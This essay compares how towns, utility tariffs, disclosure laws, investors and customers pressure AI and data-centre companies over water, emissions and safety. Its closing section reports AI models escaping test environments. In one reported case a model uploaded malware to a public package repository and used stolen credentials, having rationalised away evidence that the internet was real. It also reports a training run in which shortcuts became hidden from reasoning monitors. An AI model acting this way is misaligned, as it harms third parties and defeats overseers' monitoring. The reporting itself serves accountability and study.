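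Tucson's vote secured a data centre that doesn't evaporate water, which is a real improvement in the desert, and did so faster than any company's replenishment target could have. But a tracker that listed Project Blue as blocked in August would have been wrong by the end of the year.

### Misinformation and lost taxes

Developers complain that false claims drive much of the opposition, and some are false, such as the claim that a chatbot query uses 17 gallons of water. But false claims explain less of the opposition in these three disputes. In Southaven, the emissions estimates for the permanent plant came from xAI's own application, and residents could hear the turbines. In Cerrillos, the dispute was over how much water Google had permission to take, and the court's objection didn't depend on the mislabelled figure that misled Hao. Developers also make errors more likely when they use nondisclosure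 agreements, because residents then have to guess at the details.

Lost revenue is a stronger objection. Data centres can bring investment, new infrastructure and property tax, as Trapnell notes, and they need few schools or roads. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from them. A town that bans data centres gives up that income, and if the developer builds in the next county, the town may still share the traffic and the strain on the grid.

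How much a town loses depends on the deal. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that the Southaven development should include six data centres and create 100 jobs, and that projects across Mississippi come with tax breaks that can last decades. The NAACP cites a study that estimates the health damage from the permanent turbines' particle pollution at $30 million to $44 million a year, or at least $300,000 a year per job. The NAACP is a party to the dispute, and the figure leaves out any tax the site pays. The case for negotiating instead of banning is much better where a company pays its property tax in full, as Microsoft has promised to do.

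### What the threat of delay can achieve

Local opposition works mainly by delaying projects. Suppose a finished data centre would earn its owner $100 million a month, and opponents have a 40% chance of delaying it by six months. The owner's expected loss is $240 million. If a different cooling system costs $50 million and removes most of the opposition, the owner should buy it, even if it doesn't care about harm to the local river.

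AI companies are in a great hurry to add data-centre capacity. SpaceX plans to add about 13 gigawatts in 2027, roughly as much as Google has added since 1999, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). This hurry strengthens opponents when a company needs approval before it can start, as in Tucson, but weakens them when it can start without approval, because each month of early operation is worth more than the likely fine.

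A developer may also sue a town that rejects its project. Residents of Saline, Michigan, opposed a $16 billion data centre, and the local board refused to rezone the land. The developer sued, the township settled, and construction began soon after. A small local government has reason to settle when it faces years of legal bills.

In these cases, the outcome depended more on which side the higher authorities took than on how poor the place was, although poorer places have less money for lawyers and more need of the tax revenue. Colossus stands near Boxtown, a poor and mostly Black part of Memphis, but Southaven lost despite being a fairly comfortable suburb, and Cerrillos, a working-class district, won. Mississippi's regulator, its governor and the Justice Department all backed xAI, while a Chilean court reopened the permit in the Cerrillos case.

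Permits, lawsuits and local votes don't give a town much reason to fight over carbon. The Southaven plant could emit 6 million tons of CO2 each year. At the EPA's 2023 estimate of $190 of damage per tonne, that would do about $1 billion of harm, more than 20 times the local health damage in the study that the NAACP cites. Nearly all of that harm would fall on people who have no vote or hearing in Mississippi.

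SpaceX's next large project may reflect that difference. The company is seeking an air permit for 4 gigawatts of fuel cells for a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site in Texas, according to *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026). These fuel cells usually make electricity from natural gas without burning it, so they emit very little nitrogen oxide. That would spare the neighbours most of the smog-forming pollution that people in Southaven are suing over. SpaceX may have chosen fuel cells as much because of a turbine shortage as because of the lawsuits. If the cells ran on natural gas at 80% of capacity and emitted 0.35 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, they would still release about 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

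## Tariffs, reporting laws, investors and customers

Residents of Southaven and Tucson had to fight one project at a time. A state utility commission can set terms for every large data centre in a utility's territory, and a legislature can make every large company publish its emissions. Investors and customers can't impose such rules, but AI companies need their money.

### Paying for the grid a data centre asks for

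A tariff is the set of prices and terms on which a utility supplies a class of customers. Utilities recover the cost of lines and substations over decades, largely through charges based on how much power each customer draws. Suppose a developer asks for 500 megawatts and the utility builds for that amount, but the data centre draws only 100. At an illustrative $6 per kilowatt per month, the developer pays $7.2 million a year instead of the $36 million the utility had counted on. Other customers make up much of the difference, because regulators normally let a utility recover what it has spent.

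A large-load tariff moves that risk back to the developer, mainly by requiring it to pay for a minimum share of the capacity it reserved even if it uses less. With an 85% minimum, the developer in the example would pay $30.6 million a year. A deposit or proof of funds protects the utility if the developer goes bankrupt, and an exit fee applies if the developer leaves early.

In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff of this kind for AEP Ohio, which serves the fast-growing data-centre cluster around Columbus. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for. This applies for up to 12 years, including four years in which they build up their use. They must also show that they can afford it, and they must pay a fee if they cancel. AEP Ohio had stopped signing up new data centres in 2023 because it couldn't tell which requests were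 real. Requests came to more than 30 gigawatts before the tariff, and a few months afterwards the utility said they had fallen to 13.

AEP Ohio didn't publish which projects withdrew or why, so nobody outside the utility can say exactly how much of the missing 17 gigawatts was speculative. In the example, a developer that reserves 500 megawatts and uses 450 pays $32.4 million a year with or without the minimum, so the tariff costs little for a data centre that somebody intends to fill. It is expensive for a developer that has no tenant yet, has asked for more than it needs, or has applied to several utilities for the same project. Most of the fall probably came from developers like these. The remaining 13 gigawatts was still about 20 times what data centres in central Ohio were using in 2024, so some of it may also have been speculative.

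Some of the withdrawn projects may have been real, however. Twelve years is a long commitment for a business whose chips are out of date in five or six, and a small developer may struggle to borrow against it. Other projects may have moved to a neighbouring utility or to on-site power. The pipeline company Williams announced its Socrates gas plants, which will supply Meta's campus near Columbus, before the tariff existed but while AEP Ohio was turning data centres away. A tariff that makes the grid more expensive gives developers another reason to use on-site gas power, which would expose people living nearby to the exhaust.

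AEP Ohio's tariff changed what developers asked for, and it protects other customers from paying for unused lines. There is less evidence that it changed how much anyone built. It also doesn't address the rise in wholesale prices that new demand causes, which adds to customers' bills, because AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't own the plants that generate it. Virginia's regulator went further with Dominion Energy. From 2027, the utility's largest new customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of the generating capacity they reserve, but neither tariff charges for carbon emissions.

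Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed AEP Ohio's plan and backed a rival settlement with milder terms. One of their objections was that the plan singled out data centres. This seems to have been sincere, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft had signed a settlement in neighbouring Indiana that set an 80% minimum for all very large customers. In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, the companies offered other states much of what Ohio and Indiana already required, promising to negotiate separate rates and pay for power they didn't use.

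### California's first emissions reports

California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, covers public and private companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. That is about 2,500 firms, according to Marketplace. They must report Scope 1 emissions, from their own sources, and Scope 2 emissions, from the energy they buy. From 2027 they would also have had to report Scope 3, the emissions of their suppliers and customers. The regulator, the California Air Resources Board, moved the first deadline from August 10 to November 10, 2026, according to O'Melveny's *California Greenhouse Gas Reporting Update* (2026).

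On November 9 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a challenge by business groups to California's emissions disclosure rules. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that a divided panel let the Scope 1 and 2 duties stand but held that the Scope 3 duty probably violates the constitutional right to free speech. The judges treated a company's own emissions as commercial facts, which a state may compel companies to disclose if the rule directly serves a substantial state interest. They considered Scope 3 emissions to be other people's conduct, and a state must meet a much stricter test to compel speech about that. California failed the stricter test because Scope 3 figures are often estimates, their link to investors' decisions is remote, and the state could rely on voluntary reports or make its own estimates.

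California also argued that the law would prevent companies from misleading the public about the climate, but the court found no evidence in the record that companies that discuss climate change routinely do so.

The ruling is preliminary, and a lower court must now decide whether the Scope 3 duty can be separated from the rest of the law. If it can't, WilmerHale warns, the whole law could be struck down, including the duties that companies have just complied with.

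### The tenant's missing emissions

The distinction between Scope 2 and Scope 3 matters more to AI labs than to most companies. A lab might rent a data centre whose electricity causes 800,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. If the lab counts that electricity as its own purchase, it must report the emissions in Scope 2. If it counts the computing as a service bought from a supplier, the emissions move to Scope 3 and California does not require the lab to report them, so its report would cover its offices but not the data centre.

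The accounting rules let companies draw the boundary around what they operate, what they control financially, or what they own a share of, according to Brightest, a firm that sells reporting software. A lab that rents chips by the hour from Amazon doesn't operate, financially control or own a share of the building, so the emissions would naturally count as Scope 3. A lab that leases a whole site for years could argue that the site falls inside or outside its boundary. California's draft template would at least make companies state which approach they used.

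If a lab's landlord is itself a large company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, it would report the emissions, mixed with those of its other customers. But readers couldn't work out a particular lab's share, even though the lab decides how large a model to train. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's share-sale filing, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The Better Data Center Project expects the company's contracted sites to emit 32 million tonnes in 2028. About 6 million of those could come from gas engines that Anthropic agreed to buy, and would be Scope 1 if Anthropic operates them. How Anthropic reports the other four-fifths would depend largely on how it classifies its leases.

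The court's reasoning applies poorly to AI labs that rent computing. A clothing company's Scope 3 emissions come from thousands of factories and farms, so the estimates are rough. An AI lab rents from a handful of data-centre providers, each with an electricity meter and a contract worth billions of dollars. Electricity is also one of the lab's main running costs, so it matters to investors. Voluntary reporting was a weak alternative in this sector, where OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had published no footprint. California could try to write a narrower rule for leased data centres, which might survive.

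None of the three appears to have publicised its first filing by early December 2026, and the law let each of them report very little. For 2026 only, companies that weren't collecting emissions data in December 2024, and had no plans to, may send the regulator a letter saying so instead of any figures, according to FBM's *CARB Provides Updated Guidance on California Climate-Reporting Laws*. Anthropic was still working out how to measure its footprint in August 2026, so it may qualify.

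California's SB 253 may not have covered Anthropic. Fenwick's *10 Things Companies Need to Know About California's SB 253* says that revenue must exceed $1 billion for two consecutive years. Anthropic has said that its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, so it almost certainly earned less than that in 2024. If the test uses revenue from 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's duty to report would begin a year later. The company nevertheless told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was preparing to comply.

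SpaceX runs the gas turbines at Memphis and Southaven, so their emissions belong in its Scope 1, where the law is strongest. But its first report may omit them, because SpaceX bought xAI only in early 2026 and the first reports cover the last completed financial year.

The law caps penalties at $500,000 a year, the amount Anthropic pays SpaceX every 17 minutes for computing. So a company that files an honest report will do so to protect its reputation or stay on good terms with the state.

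### Europe's energy file

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to document each new model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the computing used if they don't know it. They have until August 2027 to do the same for models that were already on the market. A lab can't avoid this duty by renting data centers, because it applies to the model rather than the building.

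Labs give the documentation only to the EU's AI Office and national regulators, and only on request. The public and the lab's customers have no right to see the energy figure. The form in the EU's voluntary code of practice also lets a lab that can't estimate training energy, because its computing supplier withholds the necessary information, state what is missing instead. Other articles of the Act call for technical standards on energy and encourage voluntary codes, but none requires a company to publish its energy use.

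The Commission has been able to fine companies over this duty since August 2026, but the duty has not led to any published figures so far. It may still improve what regulators know, as the European reporting scheme for data centres does, though neighbours and investors can't act on unpublished figures.

### What forced disclosure has achieved before

The best-studied precedent is a law the US Congress passed in 1986, two years after the gas leak at Bhopal. It required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released every year, but didn't require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency published the results for each factory in the Toxics Release Inventory, starting in 1989.

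*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) followed the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most and found that they later cut their releases more than others in their industries. By the end of the 1990s, factories were reporting nearly half the releases they had reported in 1988 for the same chemicals.

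Part of that reported decline wasn't real. Factories estimate their releases and seldom have to measure them. Natan and Miller, in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (1998), traced many of the large reductions to changes in reporting, such as a factory reclassifying its recycling as part of the production process. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared reported cuts with data from the agency's air monitors and found that air quality hadn't always improved to match. The reports for lead and nitric acid looked most suspicious. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might come from factories that fell below the reporting threshold and stopped filing. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so regulation deserves some credit for the real cuts.

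A lab could reclassify its data centres' carbon emissions from Scope 2 to Scope 3, just as the factories reclassified their recycling.

Carbon reporting itself seems to have modest effects. According to WilmerHale, the Ninth Circuit credited studies that found emissions cuts of about 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. Downar and colleagues (2021) found a cut of about that size when Britain made listed companies put emissions in their annual reports. They compared the companies' plants with similar European ones, using emissions that regulators had already verified, so reclassification can't explain the result. But an 8% cut is small compared with the growth of AI. Google's emissions rose 18% in 2025, and growth at that rate would cancel a one-off 8% cut in about six months.

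The toxic inventory also had the advantage that newspapers could name a local factory and list the chemicals it released. SB 253 produces only one total for a whole company, and carbon does no special harm to people who live near its source. The closest equivalent for data centres would be site-by-site water and electricity figures, which Microsoft began publishing in 2026 and the EU keeps confidential.

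### Investors lose interest

The Ninth Circuit reasoned that emissions disclosures work "like product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may signal lower returns. Emissions would lower returns only if somebody eventually made the company pay for them. Investors had reason to expect this in the early 2020s, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was preparing climate disclosure rules and the head of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, called climate change a major financial risk. The SEC has since moved to scrap the rules. Raimonde and Maxwell report that funds with an environmental or social theme took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025, and that a climate alliance of the world's large banks has shut down.

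*Artificial Intelligence Versus Reality* (Felleca, Bird and Rojas, 2026) describes shareholder proposals for Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to explain how they would carry out their climate strategies. About a quarter of Big Tech shareholders have recently voted for better climate disclosure, according to Jonas Kron of Trillium, a sustainable investment firm. That is less than in the early 2020s but more than before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, and Kron thinks support has levelled off. Kristin Hull of Nia Impact Capital told Raimonde and Maxwell that European investors still ask about emissions, and she attributed the retreat in the United States to fear of retaliation.

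Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, so a shareholder proposal that he opposes can't win more than about 40%, and 25% support would mean that more than 60% of the other votes were in favour. But such proposals are normally advisory, and a board can ignore even a majority. Shareholders may have even less influence at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

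SpaceX's share sale is the clearest sign of how little investors currently care about environmental criticism, because criticism of the Memphis turbines doesn't seem to have hurt it. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the turbines, so a small drop in price could have gone unnoticed. SpaceX did revise its prospectus to list water scarcity as a business risk, but added nothing about emissions. A water shortage could shut down a data centre, while emitting too much carbon currently has no comparable consequence.

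Investors seem to care about harms that can stop construction. Before Anthropic released its prospectus, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cited a CNBC report that the document would list public hostility to AI and its data centres as a key risk. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*, reported that investors and researchers were also raising concerns about the company's governance and transparency shortly before the planned sale in November. Investors thus pass on pressure that towns and regulators have already created, but have added little of their own on carbon.

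### Customers who can see the energy label

Customers could favour efficient AI if they knew which models were efficient. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, tested whether they would. They paid 365 British workers to use a chatbot and let each choose between two models, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. They also showed 173 randomly chosen participants an energy grade for each model, modelled on the EU's appliance label. The five-star model had an F and the three-star model a B.

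When people could see the energy grade, 39.3% chose the weaker model, compared with 4.7% when they couldn't. The test statistic in the paper, 269.63, is about four times what these counts produce, but the corrected value of about 65 still rules out chance. The grade had a stronger effect on people with greener attitudes, but those attitudes made no detectable difference when people couldn't see the grade. This suggests that some people would like to use less energy but have no way to act on that preference.

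Both options were secretly the same model, GPT-4o mini. People who picked the "efficient" one still reported lower satisfaction, with a median of 5.33 against 6.00, and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, which is plausible, but participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as in how demanding they were. The finding gives companies a reason not to add a label voluntarily, since it might make customers less happy with an identical product.

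The effect would probably be smaller in real life. The participants earned £1 for about ten minutes and had no stake in the answers, while a worker with a deadline may well want the five-star model. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives a 30 to 1 ratio of energy use between reasoning models and smaller ones. At that ratio, a shift as large as the one in the experiment would cut the group's energy use by about 35%. That is a large saving from one label, but it would apply only to chats in which a person picks the model, and most of AI's electricity appears to go to other uses.

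Corporate buyers have more bargaining power than individual users. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* advises them to ask providers how much electricity each model uses per token, which region serves their requests and how carbon-intensive the grid there is. The carbon intensity of American grids varies more than fivefold, so a buyer that moves its work from the dirtiest region to the cleanest could report over 80% lower emissions from electricity. Actual emissions might fall by much less, because the clean region's power plants may already be running at full output to supply other customers.

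Most buyers currently can't get these figures. Sasha Luccioni, whose firm assesses models for corporate customers, told Raimonde and Maxwell that companies wanting to choose sustainably are "just flying blind". Luccioni's team has to measure open models and use them as stand-ins for closed ones.

The climate damage from a buyer's AI use is also small compared with its bill. The company in the white paper's example spends $100,000 a year on a leading model and, at $190 per tonne, causes about $600 to $860 of climate damage, less than 1% of that bill. A slightly better or cheaper model would easily outweigh this, so few buyers will switch providers over carbon alone.

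California's reporting rule would have given customers their most reliable reason to ask AI labs for emissions data. A company that buys AI services normally counts their emissions in its own Scope 3, so the rule would have led thousands of large customers to request the data in 2027. The Ninth Circuit's ruling has removed that legal reason for now. European law may provide another by 2029, but the EU has already narrowed its reporting directive and postponed it once.

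## The same responses to AI safety

AI models can also harm people outside the companies that build them. A model can help someone break into a hospital's computers or design a weapon, or it can take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The risk of such harm is a safety externality. Unlike water use, this risk can't be measured directly, and the worst outcomes haven't happened, so companies and critics argue about how likely they are.

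The incentive problem resembles the one with gas turbines. Suppose a new model earns its lab 100 and carries a 1% chance of doing 5,000 of damage to other people. Safeguards would cost 10 and halve that chance, saving the public an expected 25. But a lab can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth 1,000, the safeguards save it an expected 5 at most, so it has no financial reason to buy them. Still, an accident could cost a lab money, while a data-centre owner's carbon dioxide costs the owner nothing. Labs will therefore probably do somewhat more about safety than about carbon, even without outside pressure.

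### What labs publish about their models

A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. A safety framework is a lab's standing policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Google published its first framework in May 2024 and had revised it twice by September 2025. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, the automation of AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to models that act against their developers' intentions.

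Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and includes tests by outsiders and an assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published anything comparable about its emissions.

The omissions are similar, though. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report safety tests but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. Overlap between training data and tests can inflate a model's scores, but no company adequately disclosed how much there was. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing, and how people use their models after release.

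The missing usage figures matter for the same reason as the missing number of prompts in Google's energy study. If a model gives dangerous help with one malicious request in 10,000 and receives a million malicious requests a day, it will help 100 times a day. A system card can report the failure rate, but the public also needs the number of malicious requests to know the size of the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supplies part of the missing information, with case studies from seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. The case studies describe operations that the company caught and stopped, so they can't show how many it missed.

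Companies can also publish documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card (its name for a short system card), although it had promised governments that it would report its models' capabilities and limits. Fortune (2025) quoted a spokesperson who said the model had been tested before release. Google published a card a few weeks later. By then, people who wanted to question the release were in the same position as residents who learn about a data centre after the council has settled the deal.

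Confidentiality is another parallel. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that Anthropic let them share their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up rival developers. Google likewise kept its water use in The Dalles secret because competitors might learn from it.

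Anthropic has the better reason for withholding information, because a rival could make more use of research methods than of a water bill, and might increase the risk by copying them. METR also saw the evidence and kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them. European residents have no equivalent reviewer for the data-centre records that the EU keeps confidential.

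Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's prospectus counts harms to the public only as possible costs to the company, and proposes a second document about harms to everyone else. Chakravorti runs a register of AI harms that could supply the contents, and so has an interest in the proposal, but the objection is correct. A prospectus exists to protect investors, which is also why SpaceX's prospectus mentioned water scarcity but not emissions.

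### Bad news that companies volunteered

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

Anthropic found a fourth case in August while preparing records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, which had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them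 to enter a real security company's database.

At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning.

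Anthropic had some reasons to publish anyway. It had to tell the victims, who could have gone public, and OpenAI had already made a similar admission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 on August 4. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for a coordinated slowdown, which it already favoured. None of this explains why Anthropic replaced a mild account with a harsher one six weeks later. Few of the companies' environmental disclosures come close to this, but one that does is Microsoft's decision to stop using short-term certificates, which made its reported emissions jump.

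In response to the incidents, Anthropic also isolated its test environments better, set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards, and gave METR wide access for an investigation of at least eight weeks. In simulated replays, its newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic released them anyway, arguing that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and that released models carry extra safeguards.

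Google voluntarily disclosed a smaller failure in October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), by two of its safety leaders, describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, which earn a high score without doing the task properly. But according to the accompanying safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

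If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide, the number of shortcuts rose from 100 to 126 during the run, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported an improvement, because the shortcuts mentioned there fell from 89 to 80. Market-based emissions figures can mislead in the same way. In this case, Google itself pointed out that the reassuring measure was wrong, which nobody outside the company could have discovered. It risked fairly little by admitting this, because the run was small and wasn't part of any released model.

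### The White House and Seoul promises

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models, protecting them from theft and publicly reporting their limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. As with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of 2026, no one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

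Two years later Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside whether the companies had kept their promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 54% in the published version and 52% in a longer first draft. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest with 13%.

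Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, by implication earned about eight of the 15 points available to them, so even they had documented only about half of what they had promised.

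A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promises, since only one of the eight was about publishing information, and a careful company might keep its security arrangements quiet. Some signatories barely develop models, Meta releases the weights of many of its models, and Apple had less than six months between signing and the cut-off. But Wang and colleagues point out that a company with a good record could usually have earned points by publishing more. Their method is clearer than the one Potasznik used to judge environmental promises, because its questions come straight from the text of the commitments. Neither method shows whether a company would have acted the same way without promising anything.

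The companies made a stricter promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. No company had offered to stop building data centres if it missed a climate target. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* noted that the US still had no binding rules to make companies follow through. METR counted 12 published frameworks in 2025, so eight of the 20 signatories had apparently not published one, though this was the easiest part of the promise to verify.

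### When a promise gets expensive

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that holding back would do little good once another system already posed a similar danger.

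Anthropic went further in February 2026, the month it promised to cover increases in electricity prices. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. The new version committed it only to consider a delay, and only if it led the AI race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public roadmap of safety goals. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

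The argument against one lab slowing down alone is better than any the hyperscalers have given for their climate targets. If Google emits a million tonnes less carbon dioxide, the atmosphere contains roughly a million tonnes less, unless a rival takes over the work. The risk of an AI catastrophe is the chance that at least one lab causes it. Suppose three labs each have an independent 2% chance, for a total risk of 5.9%. If one lab halves its own risk by moving slowly, the total falls to 4.9%. But if its customers then go to a rival, whose risk rises to 3% as it hurries to serve them, the total returns to 5.9%.

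Whether restraint is pointless depends on how much more risk rivals take in response, and neither lab published an estimate. Anthropic was founded on the argument that a careful lab at the frontier would influence the others. If so, keeping the promise to pause would have had some value as an example, and abandoning it loses that value. By Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's reasoning about self-regulation, there was less reason to keep the promise because it had become more burdensome and the threat of a binding federal law had faded.

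Like the hyperscalers, Anthropic published and explained its retreat, but the replacement is harder to hold the company to. Cheng noted that by November 2026 the roadmap contained no goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. The company describes the roadmap as covering only "some of" its priorities, but alignment had failed in the incidents it reported that summer.

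### A limit that rivals would share

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested limits that would apply to every lab. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next fragment of a word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. Labs would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

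On November 30 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they hadn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge at least specified what its signatories would pay for.

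In Anthropic's reply of December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published the company's own curve of loss, from which perplexity is calculated. He thought the measure useful for research but flawed as a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, labs could game it, and it would push them towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A lab that reached the limit could stop improving its text prediction and put its remaining computing into that stage. Data-centre operators can get round the European label's water grade in a similar way by using chillers.

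Kaplan's criticism could be a way to delay, since no lab has to act while the labs debate the measure. But both companies disclosed information that labs rarely share, and Kaplan offered to work on better measures. The energy used per prompt reveals less to a competitor than a loss curve does, but neither lab has published a documented figure for it.

In one case, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models, in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training environment. It described the pause as "a real competitive cost". If the account is accurate, this was a change of conduct, the highest of the four levels of response, and no regulator or court had ordered it. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, because an escaped agent can damage its developer first. Carbon emissions do no such damage to the company that produces them, and no company has paused construction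 over them.

Anthropic has been less willing to act alone. Mowshowitz read its share-sale filing to mean that it would admit outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The company also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The outside evaluators would check figures like this one, which relies on ratings by the company's own models.

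Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since asked for laws to cover the rest. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles, which include outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. Anthropic has asked for nothing comparable on carbon.

### Who fought and who backed the state laws

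California's legislature passed the first major American bill on catastrophic AI risk, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to get an outside audit every year, and the state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, and Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted several, dropping a new regulator and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky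 settings.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits.

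SB 53 makes a company's voluntary safety promises legally binding, as a state commission does when it writes a company's offer to pay for power lines into a tariff. But the company still writes its own safety framework, and may weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A lab can also lower its risk of a violation by promising little, just as a company can avoid missing a climate target by not setting one.

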